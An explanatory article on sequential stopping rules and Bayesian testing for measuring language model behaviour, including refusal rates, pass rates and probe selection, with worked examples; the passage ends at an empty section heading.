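# Sequential stopping rules for probing model behaviour, and the undecided result

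## What is a sequential test of a model's behaviour?

A sequential test is a statistical test in which the tester checks the results as they come in and uses them to decide whether to collect more, rather than fixing the number of observations beforehand. Statisticians developed the method during the Second World War to inspect munitions and other goods, and researchers later adopted it for drug trials. In a test of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI agents, each observation is one run of the model. The tester gives the model an input, scores the output for some behaviour, such as a refusal or a wrong answer, and updates the probability of each explanation of that behaviour. Testing stops when one explanation is probable enough or the budget for runs is used up.

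### Why one run says little

A language model generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The software then normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely piece, and a number called the random seed determines the outcome of the draws. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on one run and full help on the next, even though the model has not changed.

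Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens with requests a model should refuse. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once in the twenty runs for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. One request for copyrighted material drew two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven complete ones. Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely next piece of text and the seed should not matter, 5% to 12% of prompts changed label from one seed to another. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding differences in the graphics chips and partly to the labelling model. For one of the tested models, at least 9 of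 the 81 changes at temperature 0 came from the labelling model alone.

A behaviour's rate is the share of runs in which it would appear if the runs went on for ever. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each prompt its own rate and point out that one run cannot separate a prompt the model passes 60% of the time from one it passes 99% of the time, because the model will probably pass either one. They gave a small OpenAI model with web search 27 research questions from a benchmark called GAIA, and it got 17 right in a single run. After repeated runs, their best estimate was that the model could answer only 6 of the 27 correctly more than 90% of the time. A single run can also make a model look less capable than it is. On 15 simulated household tasks, an agent failed four in one run, but it solved two of those four in at least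 10 of 15 attempts. If the scorer is erratic, as Larsen's judge sometimes was, the measured rate depends on the scorer as well as the model.

### Hypotheses, odds and evidence

A probe is one input or task given to the model under test, with its output scored for the behaviour in question. Sending the same prompt again counts as a new probe. A hypothesis is a claim about the model. In the simplest case, it specifies the probability of every possible score, as in "the model passes this task in 60% of runs". The prior is the probability the tester gives a hypothesis before the first probe, and the posterior is the probability after seeing the scores. The tester uses the likelihood ratio to update the prior to the posterior. This ratio is how many times more probable the observed scores are under one hypothesis than under another.

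Bayes' rule, which connects these quantities, is simplest in odds. A hypothesis with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, used the rule to break ciphers but introduced it with an everyday example. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two in three of those men die in their beds, and that only one in four of all other men do. Turing noted that these figures were surely very inaccurate. Now suppose a man died in his bed. The prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4, and the likelihood ratio is 2/3 divided by 1/4, or 8/3. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. The observation has doubled the probability of heart failure from 0.2 to 0.4,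 but other causes combined are still more likely.

Further evidence multiplies the odds in the same way, provided the pieces are independent under each hypothesis. Turing goes on to suppose that the man's father died of heart failure, a factor of 2.4, and that his bedroom was on the ground floor, a factor of 10. The odds are now 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. A tester using a posterior threshold of 0.95, the probability a hypothesis must reach before the test may declare it, would need another piece of evidence.

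By the same arithmetic, a single run usually gives little evidence about a model. Kher and colleagues compare pass rates of 60% and 99%. If the two rates start out equally likely, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.60, or 1.65, in favour of the higher rate, and raises that rate's probability from 0.50 to 0.62. A failure would be far more informative, since it is 40 times more probable at the lower rate (0.40 against 0.01), but a model that mostly passes seldom produces one.

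Turing also warned that such a calculation assumes that one of the listed theories is true, when there may be others that nobody has suggested yet. For example, if a model's true pass rate is 80%, a test that allows only for 60% and 99% will in the long run increasingly favour 60%, and the posterior will not show that both are wrong.

### Testing after every run

The usual way to deal with varying results is to run each prompt a fixed number of times, say twenty, and count how often the behaviour appears. This is easy to plan and explain, but it uses as many runs on the obvious cases as on the hard ones. For one of Larsen's models, 68% of the prompts drew the same label in all twenty runs, so most of those runs only repeated what the first few had shown. For borderline prompts, twenty runs can be too few, because a behaviour that appears in 10 of them could still have a true rate anywhere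 from roughly 30% to 70%. Testers can't tell beforehand which prompts will be easy, but if they check after every run, they can stop early on those and use the saved runs on the rest.

Factory inspectors faced the same problem much earlier. Armitage's *Sequential Analysis* describes a manufacturer who passes most batches after little inspection and examines the doubtful ones more closely. In 1929 Dodge and Romig designed two-stage schemes of this sort, in which the inspector drew a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive.

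The practice of checking after every single item grew out of a Navy captain's complaint. Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes Friedman's own account. The US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. The standard statistical method was to fire a set number of paired rounds, perhaps 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. The captain objected to W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that this might be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer could see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the new design was plainly worse, or better than anyone had hoped.

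Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test of variable length could outperform the best test of fixed length. They were not sure they could do the mathematics, so they took the idea to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald was unenthusiastic at first, according to Wallis's recollections, which are reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020). He phoned the next day to say that the idea was logical and such tests might exist, but his hunch was that they would be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that the tests did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to construct them. Siegmund's *Sequential Analysis Tests and Confidence Intervals* traces the theory to the wartime demand for cheaper inspection, which also produced parallel work in Britain. Turing's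 codebreakers independently developed a similar method.

In Wald's procedure, an inspector checks one item at a time and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it, or inspects another item. In the version that became standard, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the likelihood ratio determines the choice. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), the investigator first chooses an acceptable risk for each wrong decision, then collects cases until the evidence is strong enough for one action or the other.

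ISO's standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) puts the greatest reduction in average sample size at 85% for lots of very good quality, against 37% for two-stage schemes. It also lists two drawbacks. Nobody knows in advance how long an inspection will last, and testing items one at a time is much slower where many could be tested side by side. The second drawback matters for language models, since a tester can often launch a hundred runs together and get all the results in little more time than one run takes. Checking after each small batch is a compromise, and it still counts as sequential testing on Armitage's definition.

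### What "continue" becomes at the cap

An SPRT almost always stops eventually, but Armitage notes that an individual test can run very long. Testers therefore set a probe budget, or cap, which is the largest number or total cost of probes that the test may use. At the cap, Wald's third choice, continuing the test, is no longer available, and something has to replace it. Wald suggested taking whichever decision then seemed most appropriate. Similarly, under the ISO standard, inspection ended at a number of items chosen beforehand, and the inspector then had to accept the lot or not, using limits set for that point. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (Kazin, 2026) instead lists "inconclusive" as a verdict beside accept and reject.

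The stopping rule determines after each probe whether to continue, and the decision rule determines what to conclude once probing has stopped, including when it stops at the cap. The two are easy to confuse in Wald's test because crossing a threshold both ends the sampling and determines the conclusion. More formal treatments separate them. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis*, for example, uses one set for the states in which observation ends and another for the final decisions.

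Kazin's coin-flip example shows that the result of a test can depend on when the tester stops, even if the decision rule stays the same. The coin counts as fair if its rate of heads is between 45% and 55%. The tester finds the narrowest range of rates that holds 95% of the posterior probability, then accepts the coin as fair if the whole range lies within those limits and rejects it if the whole range lies outside them. If the range straddles a limit, the result is inconclusive. On the same sequence of flips, a tester who stopped after 126 flips would have rejected fairness, one who stopped after 598 would have had no verdict, and one who stopped after 804 would have accepted fairness. Kazin picked the sequence by hand, so it does not show how often such reversals happen.

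### Three questions about a model

Testers may want to know whether the rate of some behaviour exceeds a limit, for instance whether an agent finishes a task more than 90% of the time. The hypothesis then covers a range of rates. Kher and colleagues handle this with a prior over every rate from 0 to 1, a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After r passes in n runs, the posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters α + r and β + n − r, and the share of it above the limit is the probability that the true rate exceeds the limit. If all rates are equally probable at the start (α = β = 1), one pass raises the probability that the true rate is above 90% from 0.10 to 0.19, and it takes 28 passes without a failure to bring it above 0.95.

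When the question is instead which of several explanations of a behaviour is true, the choice of probe can matter as much as the number of probes. An agent that keeps failing a task may lack the skill, or it may have misread the instructions. Running the task again does little to separate these explanations, because another failure is likely either way. Rewriting the instructions might separate them, because success would then be much more likely if the agent had misread the original instructions than if it lacked the skill.

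Testers also ask whether a model has changed. A company can replace the model behind a product name without changing the name, so a customer who measured a refusal rate of 5% in spring may want to know in autumn whether it still holds. The hypotheses are the old rate and some other rate, but the old rate was estimated from a limited number of runs, so an apparent change may only reflect an error in the spring measurement. A result of "no change" may also soon be out of date, because the company may replace the model the following week.

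## How does a posterior threshold decide when to stop?

The simplest sequential test compares two hypotheses that each specify an exact rate for a behaviour, such as 10% and 30% of runs. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) stops once the likelihood ratio between them is far enough above or below 1. A posterior threshold gives the same rule, except that the likelihood ratio needed to stop depends on the prior.

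### Adding up the evidence

Long products are awkward to handle, so testers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product of likelihood ratios into a sum. Call the two hypotheses H₀ and H₁. Each run adds this amount to a running total:

ln (probability of the score under H₁ ÷ probability of the score under H₀)

The total starts at zero, rises when a score fits H₁ better and falls when it fits H₀ better. In the SPRT, the tester fixes an upper bound above zero and a lower bound below it. The tester declares H₁ if the total reaches the upper bound and H₀ if it reaches the lower bound. Otherwise, the tester runs the model again.

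For yes-or-no scores, the total depends only on the number of runs and how many showed the behaviour. Lauritzen (2004), in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, uses this to draw the test as a graph of the number of runs that showed the behaviour against the number of runs so far. The two bounds become parallel sloping lines, and testing continues while the count stays between them. A tester can therefore work out all the stopping points beforehand and only has to count during the test.

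If H₁ is true, the average step is upward, so the total eventually reaches the upper bound unless it hits the lower one first. The reverse holds under H₀. Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives a stronger result, Stein's lemma. For independent runs at any fixed rate, the probability that the test is still going after n runs shrinks at least geometrically, so very long tests are rare.

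### Where Wald's bounds come from

A test between two hypotheses has two error probabilities: α, the probability of declaring H₁ when H₀ is true, and β, the probability of declaring H₀ when H₁ is true. The tester chooses both and needs to find the bounds that produce those error rates. This time the upper bound, B, and the lower bound, A, are likelihood ratios rather than logarithms.

Lauritzen derives the upper bound by considering every sequence of scores that ends with the tester declaring H₁. The likelihood ratio is at least B at that point, so each of these sequences is at least B times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Added together, their probabilities come to 1 − β under H₁ and to α under H₀. It follows that 1 − β is at least B × α, and the same argument with the hypotheses swapped covers the lower bound. If the ratio always landed exactly on a bound, both inequalities would become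 equalities:

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α)

Wald's approximate bounds on the likelihood ratio are 19 and 1/19 when both error probabilities are 5%. They already account for the tester checking after every run.

In practice the ratio moves in jumps and usually lands a little beyond the bound, which statisticians call overshoot. Lauritzen considers the resulting error negligible in most interesting cases. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, are more concerned, and criticise common software packages for still using the approximate bounds. Those bounds guarantee only that the two error probabilities add up to no more than α + β, so one of them can exceed its target. With two targets of 5%, the excess is small, because neither error can go above 5.3%. A tester who wants a strict guarantee can use 1/α and β instead,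 which are 20 and 1/20 in this case.

Overshoot also wastes runs, because the tester ends up with more evidence than the bound required. Fischer and Ramdas reduce some of this waste by enlarging each run's likelihood ratio as far as they can without weakening the error guarantee. In all their simulations, the resulting test needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate test and kept both error rates within their targets.

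### The same rule with the prior built in

The prior odds stay fixed during the test, so by Bayes' rule the posterior reaches a given threshold at exactly the moment the likelihood ratio reaches a corresponding bound. For a posterior threshold c on both hypotheses, the bounds are:

B = c/(1 − c) ÷ prior odds of H₁ and A = (1 − c)/c ÷ prior odds of H₁

With equal priors, the prior odds are 1, and a posterior threshold of 0.95 gives bounds of 19 and 1/19 on the likelihood ratio. Wald's test uses the same bounds when both error probabilities are set to 5%, so the two rules would stop on the same run and reach the same conclusion.

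Purdue's *Session 21*, a lecture on signal detection, derives the posterior rule from the penalties for errors and observations. Suppose a wrong declaration carries a penalty of 1 and each observation carries some small penalty. After any observation, the tester faces the same problem as at the start, with the same penalties and the same unlimited supply of observations, except that the probability of H₁ has changed. The best policy is therefore to continue while that probability lies between two fixed levels. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, points out that penalties already incurred are irrelevant, because the tester is deciding only whether the next observation is worth its penalty.

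Calculating the best two levels from the penalties is hard except in special cases, and according to the Purdue lecture, people often choose them by ad hoc methods. The popular 0.95 is a convention of this kind. It also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which may be wrong if the behaviour is dangerous.

### A behaviour that appears in 10% or 30% of runs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model invents a citation in 10% or in 30% of its runs on some prompt. The two rates start out equally likely, and the posterior threshold is 0.95. A run with an invented citation is a hit, and any other run is clean.

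A hit is three times as probable under the 30% hypothesis as under the 10% hypothesis, so it adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log-odds of the 30% hypothesis. A clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.90, so it subtracts 0.25, and it takes more than four clean runs to cancel one hit. The test stops when the log-odds reach ln 19, about 2.94, or fall to −2.94.

The tester can declare 30% after three hits at the start, which bring the log-odds to 3.30 and the posterior for 30% to 0.96. Declaring 10% takes twelve clean runs at the start, because after eleven the posterior for 10% is still only 0.94. Mixed results take longer. If the first seven runs are hit, clean, clean, hit, clean, hit, hit, the log-odds after each run are 1.10, 0.85, 0.60, 1.69, 1.44, 2.54 and 3.64, and the tester declares 30% after the seventh.

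The stopping points for the first few hits are:

| Hits so far | Declare 30% if the latest hit came by run | Declare 10% if there are still no more hits at run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 18 |
| 2 | – | 23 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 |
| 4 | 9 | 34 |
| 5 | 15 | 39 |

Tightening the bounds from 19 to 20 hardly changes this table. Three hits or twelve clean runs at the start still settle the test. A tester who worries more about missing the higher rate could require a posterior of 0.99 before declaring that the rate is 10%, which would take 19 clean runs at the start rather than 12.

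Coad estimates the average length of the test by dividing the average total when the test stops by the average step. If the true rate is 30%, the average step is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154. The total ends near 2.94 in about 95% of tests and near −2.94 in the rest, which averages 2.65, so the test takes about 17 runs on average. At a true rate of 10%, the average step is smaller in size, at −0.116, and the average length is about 23 runs. The real averages are somewhat higher because these figures ignore overshoot, which is significant when a single hit covers more than a third of the distance to the bound.

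The test takes longest when the true rate is about 19%, which matches neither hypothesis. Hits and clean runs then cancel out on average, so the total has no drift in either direction. The average length is roughly the square of the bound divided by the variance of one step, or 8.67/0.276, which is about 31 runs. With a cap of 20 runs, many such tests would reach the cap before the bound. Those that do reach the bound leave the tester at least 95% sure of a wrong rate, as Turing's warning about unlisted theories would suggest.

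The gap between the two rates affects the number of runs more than anything else in the set-up. If the tester wanted to separate 10% from 20% instead, the same formulas would give about 72 runs at the lower rate and 60 at the higher one, more than three times as many as before.

### Is any other test faster?

In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that, for two simple hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, no other test with error probabilities as low or lower needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test, whichever hypothesis is true. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong because even a test that takes longer under H₁ cannot finish sooner on average under H₀ without raising an error probability.

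The theorem applies only when each hypothesis specifies the probability of every score, the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and the rival test has a finite average length. Fresh runs of one prompt on one model can meet the second condition, but not if the company updates the model during the test. Length here is measured in observations rather than hours.

It also does not cover rates between the two hypotheses. The Census Bureau's *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* compares the SPRT with a variant called the 2-SPRT, which Lorden published in 1976 to shorten the test for those intermediate rates. In the citation example, these would be rates around 19%.

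In the citation example, a tester using a fixed-length test needs 41 runs to keep both error probabilities at or below 5%, declaring 30% if there are eight or more hits. The SPRT's averages of 17 and 23 runs are about half that.

*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) studies an idealised version in which evidence arrives continuously and so never overshoots the threshold. With both error probabilities at 5%, the sequential test needs 51% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size test with the same error probabilities. The saving grows as the tester demands more certainty, from 46% at error probabilities of 10% to 58% at 1%. When the two error probabilities are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, but the upper figure is out of reach in practice, since even 74% would require an error probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. When they are very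 unequal, the saving can almost disappear if the true hypothesis is the one that takes longer to confirm.

*AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to AI agents. In its example, the test checks whether an agent still passes a task at least 90% of the time or has dropped to 80% or less, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real drop. A fixed test would need about 109 runs. By Coad's formulas, the sequential test would need about 54 on average if the true rate is exactly 90% or exactly 80%. It would stop and conclude that the agent still meets the 90% rate after twenty straight passes from the start, or that it has dropped after five straight failures. *AgentAssay* cites the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem for this test, but the theorem covers only two exact rates, not ranges like these. The test also uses Wald's approximate bounds, which, as Fischer and Ramdas point out, do not guarantee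 the minimum average number of runs.

### What a strong prior does to the test

A tester may have good reason to give the higher rate a lower prior. Suppose that only one model in a hundred invents citations in 30% of runs and that the rest do so in 10%. The prior odds of the 30% hypothesis are then 1 to 99. A posterior of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so the likelihood ratio has to reach 99 × 19, or 1,881. Six hits in a row give a ratio of only 729, so the tester needs seven in a row.

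That seems reasonable for a surprising claim. But the 10% hypothesis starts at 0.99, which is past the threshold before the model has run. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the lower bound is now 99/19, or 5.2, while the ratio starts at 1. Under the MIT notes' definition of the SPRT, when the lower bound is at or above 1, the test accepts the hypothesis for that bound without taking any observations. Requiring at least one run would not help much, since even a hit would leave the 10% hypothesis at 0.97.

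One argument for accepting this is that, if the prior is right, declaring 10% without a test is correct 99 times in 100, which is more often than the threshold requires. But a tester who did this for 1,000 models would miss all of the roughly ten with the higher rate, and anyone who received the results would mistake the prior for findings about those models. The prior may also be a guess, or come from older models that behaved differently.

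A posterior threshold therefore needs to be combined with a minimum amount of evidence. One option is a minimum number of runs, but the tester could still declare a hypothesis that the runs count against. For example, two hits in ten runs slightly favour the 30% hypothesis, by a factor of 1.2, yet with this prior the posterior for 10% would be 0.99 and the tester would declare it. A better safeguard is to require that the runs favour the declared hypothesis by some minimum likelihood ratio. Reaching a ratio of 3 would take five clean runs at the start, and reaching 19 would take twelve, as many as with equal priors. With this requirement, the prior can still make a surprising conclusion harder to reach, but the tester cannot declare an expected one based on the prior alone.

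### When the rate could be anything

To test whether the rate exceeds a limit, the tester can use the beta prior of Kher and colleagues and stop when the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the limit rises to 0.95 or falls to 0.05.

The prior can be just as influential here, though its effect is harder to see. Suppose the limit is 20%, which lies between the two rates of the citation example, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally probable at first. This seemingly neutral prior gives a probability of 0.80 to a rate above the limit, because four fifths of all rates lie there. A single hit raises that to 0.96 and ends the test, while stopping in the other direction would take thirteen clean runs. A beta prior with α = 1 and β = 3.1 puts about half its weight on each side of 20%. With that prior, the tester needs three hits or eleven clean runs at the start, nearly the same as in the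 two-rate test.

Spreading the prior over many rates also increases the number of runs needed. *Efficiency in sequential testing* compares the SPRT, which uses a single rate or effect size under H₁, with a sequential Bayes factor test, which averages over a range of them. In the simulations, the SPRT always needed the smallest sample on average, and the Bayes factor test came closer as its prior narrowed around the true value. A wide default prior typically needed the largest sample. The comparison favours the SPRT because the true value was exactly the one specified for it, and a tester who specifies the wrong value loses that advantage.

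A single limit also has the drawback that the number of runs needed grows without bound as the true rate approaches the limit. The two-rate test avoids this because the tester in effect accepts either answer for rates between the two, so even the true rate that takes longest to decide needs about 31 runs on average.

### When there are many hypotheses

The posterior rule extends easily to more than two hypotheses. The tester updates the probability of each one and stops when any of them passes the threshold. With more hypotheses, each starts at a lower probability. If there are ten equally likely hypotheses, each starts at 0.10, and the evidence has to favour one over the other nine combined by a factor of 9 × 19, or 171, to bring its probability to 0.95.

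Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, use such a rule to reduce the number of answers needed for self-consistency, a common method of putting the same question to a language model many times and keeping the most common answer. Self-consistency tends to be more accurate than a single attempt, and it usually draws a fixed number of answers. Huang and colleagues instead stop when the posterior probability that the leading answer is the one the model gives most often reaches 1 − δ, where δ is the risk of error they will accept.

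If only two answers are possible, the rule reduces to Wald's test. The tester stops once one answer has been given a fixed number of times more than the other. With a threshold of 0.95 and a model that gives its more common answer 70% of the time, the required lead is four.

With more possible answers, the tester needs a prior, but an ordinary one would assume which answer is most common, which is what the test is meant to find out. Huang and colleagues use a prior about only the shape of the distribution. For example, the tester might assume that the most common answer turns up half the time and the next one a fifth of the time, without assuming which answers these are. Computing the posterior exactly requires summing over every way of matching the observed answers to those frequencies, and with eight answers there can be 40,320. To avoid this, Huang and colleagues keep only three counts,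 for the most common answer so far, the second most common, and all the others combined. They prove that if the shape is known, this shortcut loses nothing in the limit as δ approaches zero.

Huang and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated questions with eight possible answers, the most common of which had a probability of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.95, the three-count version drew 12.4 answers on average and found the most common one in 96.4% of 10,000 trials. An existing method that uses a flat beta prior drew 24.6, about twice as many, but was right in 99.5% of trials. It is fairer to compare the methods at equal accuracy. With each set to reach 97.8%, the new method drew 14.4 answers and the old one 16.7, a reduction of 14%. Much of the larger reduction at the 0.95 threshold therefore comes from stopping closer to the accuracy the user asked for.

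They then replayed recorded answers from three language models on three sets of questions. The true shape is unknown for a new question, so they took the shapes seen in 70% of the questions as candidates and tested the rule on the remaining 30%. The average numbers of answers at a threshold of 0.99 were as follows, with the new rule first and the flat-prior method second:

| Questions | Qwen-2.5-72B | GPT-4o mini | LLaMA-3.1-405B |
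|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 6.2 / 8.0 | 5.1 / 7.6 | 9.1 / 12.0 |
| DisambiguationQA (harder reasoning about language) | 7.4 / 9.6 | 14.2 / 12.6 | 6.6 / 11.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 3.0 / 6.9 | 3.8 / 8.3 | 2.6 / 7.0 |

The savings were largest on arithmetic, where they ranged from 54% to 62%. The new rule needed more answers than the old one in one of the nine cases. The share of questions answered correctly differed by less than one percentage point in all nine.

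Lower thresholds bring back the problem of the strong prior. At 0.95, the new rule stopped after one answer on every arithmetic question and, for two of the three models, on the everyday reasoning questions too. The models had nearly always given the same answer repeatedly on earlier questions of the same kind, so the first answer was more than 95% likely to be the most common one. The rule met the 95% target on average, with accuracies between 95.3% and 98.2%. But one answer cannot show whether a question is one of the few on which the model's answers vary, and a person testing a model's behaviour usually wants to find those questions.

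The flat-prior method failed more plainly in the simulation. At a threshold of 0.7 it also stopped after one answer, because a flat beta prior gives a probability of 0.75 to whichever answer comes first, but it was right only 50.4% of the time. Its posterior was wrong, whereas the learned prior had given a correct average that gave little information about the individual question. Requiring a minimum likelihood ratio, or at least a second and third answer, would guard against both failures.

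The most common answer may also be false. It was correct on 87.6% of the everyday reasoning questions, and Huang and colleagues leave open how to extend the rule to the rest. *CGES* also stops when one candidate answer passes a posterior threshold, but it builds the posterior from confidence signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. A rare answer can therefore pass the threshold if the signals favour it strongly enough. The result depends on how well those signals predict correctness.

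## Which probe should be run next, and who should decide when to stop?

In the citation example, the tester had only one prompt, so the only decision after each run was whether to stop. Most testers also have to choose what to run next. They may have hundreds of prompts and too few runs to test them all thoroughly, or several explanations of one behaviour and various probes that might tell them apart. They can leave this choice, and the decision to stop, to a formula or to a language model acting as the investigator.

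### Dividing runs among many prompts

Kher and colleagues estimate how many prompts in a set have a pass rate above some limit, because an average can hide large differences. In one experiment, a judge model compared two small OpenAI models on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a set of general requests. The judge preferred the first model about half the time overall, but by the best estimate, it preferred the first model more than 75% of the time on 23 prompts, and the second on about 20 others.

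Each prompt has its own beta posterior, which gives the probability q that its pass rate is above the limit. Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent, so the expected number of prompts above the limit is the sum of the q's, and the variance of that number is the sum of q(1 − q). A prompt adds most to the variance when q is 0.5 and almost nothing when q is close to 0 or 1. Before each run, the algorithm works out how far one more run of each prompt would lower the variance on average:

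expected fall = q(1 − q) − [θ × q₁(1 − q₁) + (1 − θ) × q₀(1 − q₀)]

Here θ is the probability that the prompt passes, and q₁ and q₀ are the values q would take after a pass and after a failure. The algorithm runs the prompt with the largest expected fall in q, updates its posterior and repeats.

Suppose the limit is 90% and all rates are equally likely at first. A prompt that has passed five of ten runs has a q of 0.0003, so even a run that settled the question would lower the variance by only 0.0003. A prompt that has passed nine of nine has a q of 0.65. Another pass would raise this to 0.69 and a failure would lower it to 0.30, so the expected fall in variance is 0.012, about 40 times the most that a run of the first prompt could achieve. The next run should therefore go to the prompt that has never failed.

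The tester doesn't know θ, so Kher and colleagues try two ways of choosing a value for it. The greedy method uses the mean of the prompt's posterior. Thompson sampling draws a rate at random from the posterior, so it occasionally tests a prompt that looks unpromising, in case the current estimate is wrong. This exploration did not seem to help in their experiments, where the greedy method was slightly more efficient.

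The baseline for both methods was round-robin testing, which runs every prompt equally often. The greedy method needed 43–44% fewer runs on average for the GAIA research questions and the household tasks, and more than 50% fewer for MT-Bench. On GAIA, it needed about 8 runs per prompt instead of 14.

These savings depend on what counts as accurate. Kher and colleagues measured each method's error against the estimate from all their stored runs (20 per prompt for GAIA and the household tasks). After ten runs per prompt on GAIA, round-robin's error was 3.4 times the greedy method's. When they instead measured error against the number of prompts whose observed pass rate over the stored runs was above the limit, the ratio fell to 1.1. They point out that this count is itself noisy with only 20 runs per prompt. The 43–44% is therefore how much sooner the greedy method reaches the estimate that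 all the stored runs would give, which may still differ from the truth.

The greedy method saved nothing on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests where a refusal counts as a pass. The limit there was 95%, and the model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time. With a flat prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%, so almost every prompt needed many runs and the order of testing made little difference. At limits of 80% or below, the method saved 54–84%. A limit of 80% takes only 13 refusals in a row, so the algorithm can settle most prompts quickly and use its remaining runs on the few doubtful ones. But a tester should not lower the limit just to save runs. If a model refuses a harmful request 80% of the time, someone who sends it five times has a 67% chance of getting an answer.

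With very small budgets, the greedy method may not reach every prompt. After an average of one run per prompt, it had tried 67% of the GAIA questions and only 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts, so the estimate for the rest came entirely from the prior. It had tried every prompt by the time the average reached two runs on GAIA and four on JailbreakBench. A tester on a tight budget could avoid the problem by running every prompt once before letting the algorithm choose.

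If the algorithm chooses prompts separately for each of two models being compared, part of the difference in their results may come from the different choices. Kher and colleagues therefore add up the expected falls for both models and run both on the same prompt. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 runs per model, this joint method picked the better model 84% of the time, against 73% for round-robin. Separate greedy choices did better, at 92%, but the two models almost never received the same runs.

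### Choosing the probe that separates explanations

When the question is which of several explanations is true, the tester wants the probe whose result will narrow them down the most. The usual measure of how much uncertainty remains is entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where p(h) is the current probability of explanation h. Entropy is 0 when one explanation is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. The expected information gain (EIG) of a probe a is the entropy now minus the average entropy after its result:

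EIG(a) = H(p) − Σ P(o | a) × H(p after outcome o)

The sum covers every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the average of the outcome's probabilities under each explanation, weighted by the current probability of that explanation. If some probes cost more than others, the tester runs the probe with the highest EIG(a)/c(a), where c(a) is the cost of probe a.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example is equally likely to lack the skill for the task or to misread the instructions. If the tester repeats the task unchanged, the agent might succeed 5% of the time if it lacks the skill and 10% of the time if it misreads the instructions, which gives an expected information gain of 0.007 bits. With rewritten instructions, the success rates might be 5% and 80%, which gives 0.48 bits, about 70 times as much. Rewriting the instructions would be the better choice even if it took ten times the resources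 of another plain run.

This rule looks only one probe ahead, so it can undervalue a probe that is useful only alongside another. It also requires the tester to know how probable each outcome is under each explanation. The 5%, 10% and 80% in the example are invented. A tester with the wrong figures would choose the wrong probes and then draw the wrong conclusions from the results.

An older approach concentrates on the leading explanation. *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992), a reprint of a 1959 paper, describes a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and whose ideas become more definite as data come in. Chernoff's procedure takes the explanation that currently fits best, assumes it is true, and picks the experiment that would then separate it fastest from its closest rival. Albert (1961) notes in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of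 Nature* that Chernoff proved this procedure asymptotically optimal when the number of explanations is finite, meaning that its average cost approaches the lowest possible as the tester demands increasingly strong evidence. This is less reassuring for a test of twenty runs, in which the explanation that fits best early on may well be wrong.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, apply the same idea to queries with different prices. A decision-maker has to choose between two answers, A and B, and can consult several language models that differ in accuracy, price and speed. For each model, Li and colleagues calculate how much a query adds to the log-likelihood ratio on average if A is true and if B is true. The decision-maker queries the model that supplies the most evidence for the currently favoured answer relative to its price and waiting time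 combined, so the choice of model can change when the favoured answer does. Querying stops when the posterior probability of either answer reaches a threshold.

The best model for confirming an answer may be one that recognises it less often but rarely gives it in error. Suppose one judge model flags 99% of harmful responses but clears only 60% of harmless ones, while another flags 60% and clears 99%. If a response is harmful, the second judge supplies an average of 2.09 units of log-evidence per query and the first only 0.86. A flag from the second judge is stronger evidence because it flags only 1% of harmless responses, compared with 40% for the first.

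Li and colleagues prove that two such specialists are enough to get close to the lowest possible cost at high confidence, however many models are available. Relying on a single model can be arbitrarily more expensive. When each query gives only weak evidence, the best plan that fixes the number of queries beforehand costs four times as much as the best sequential one. These results assume that repeated queries to one model are independent once the true answer is fixed. A judge that misreads a response once will probably misread it again, so repeated queries may provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

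### Which probes are worth building?

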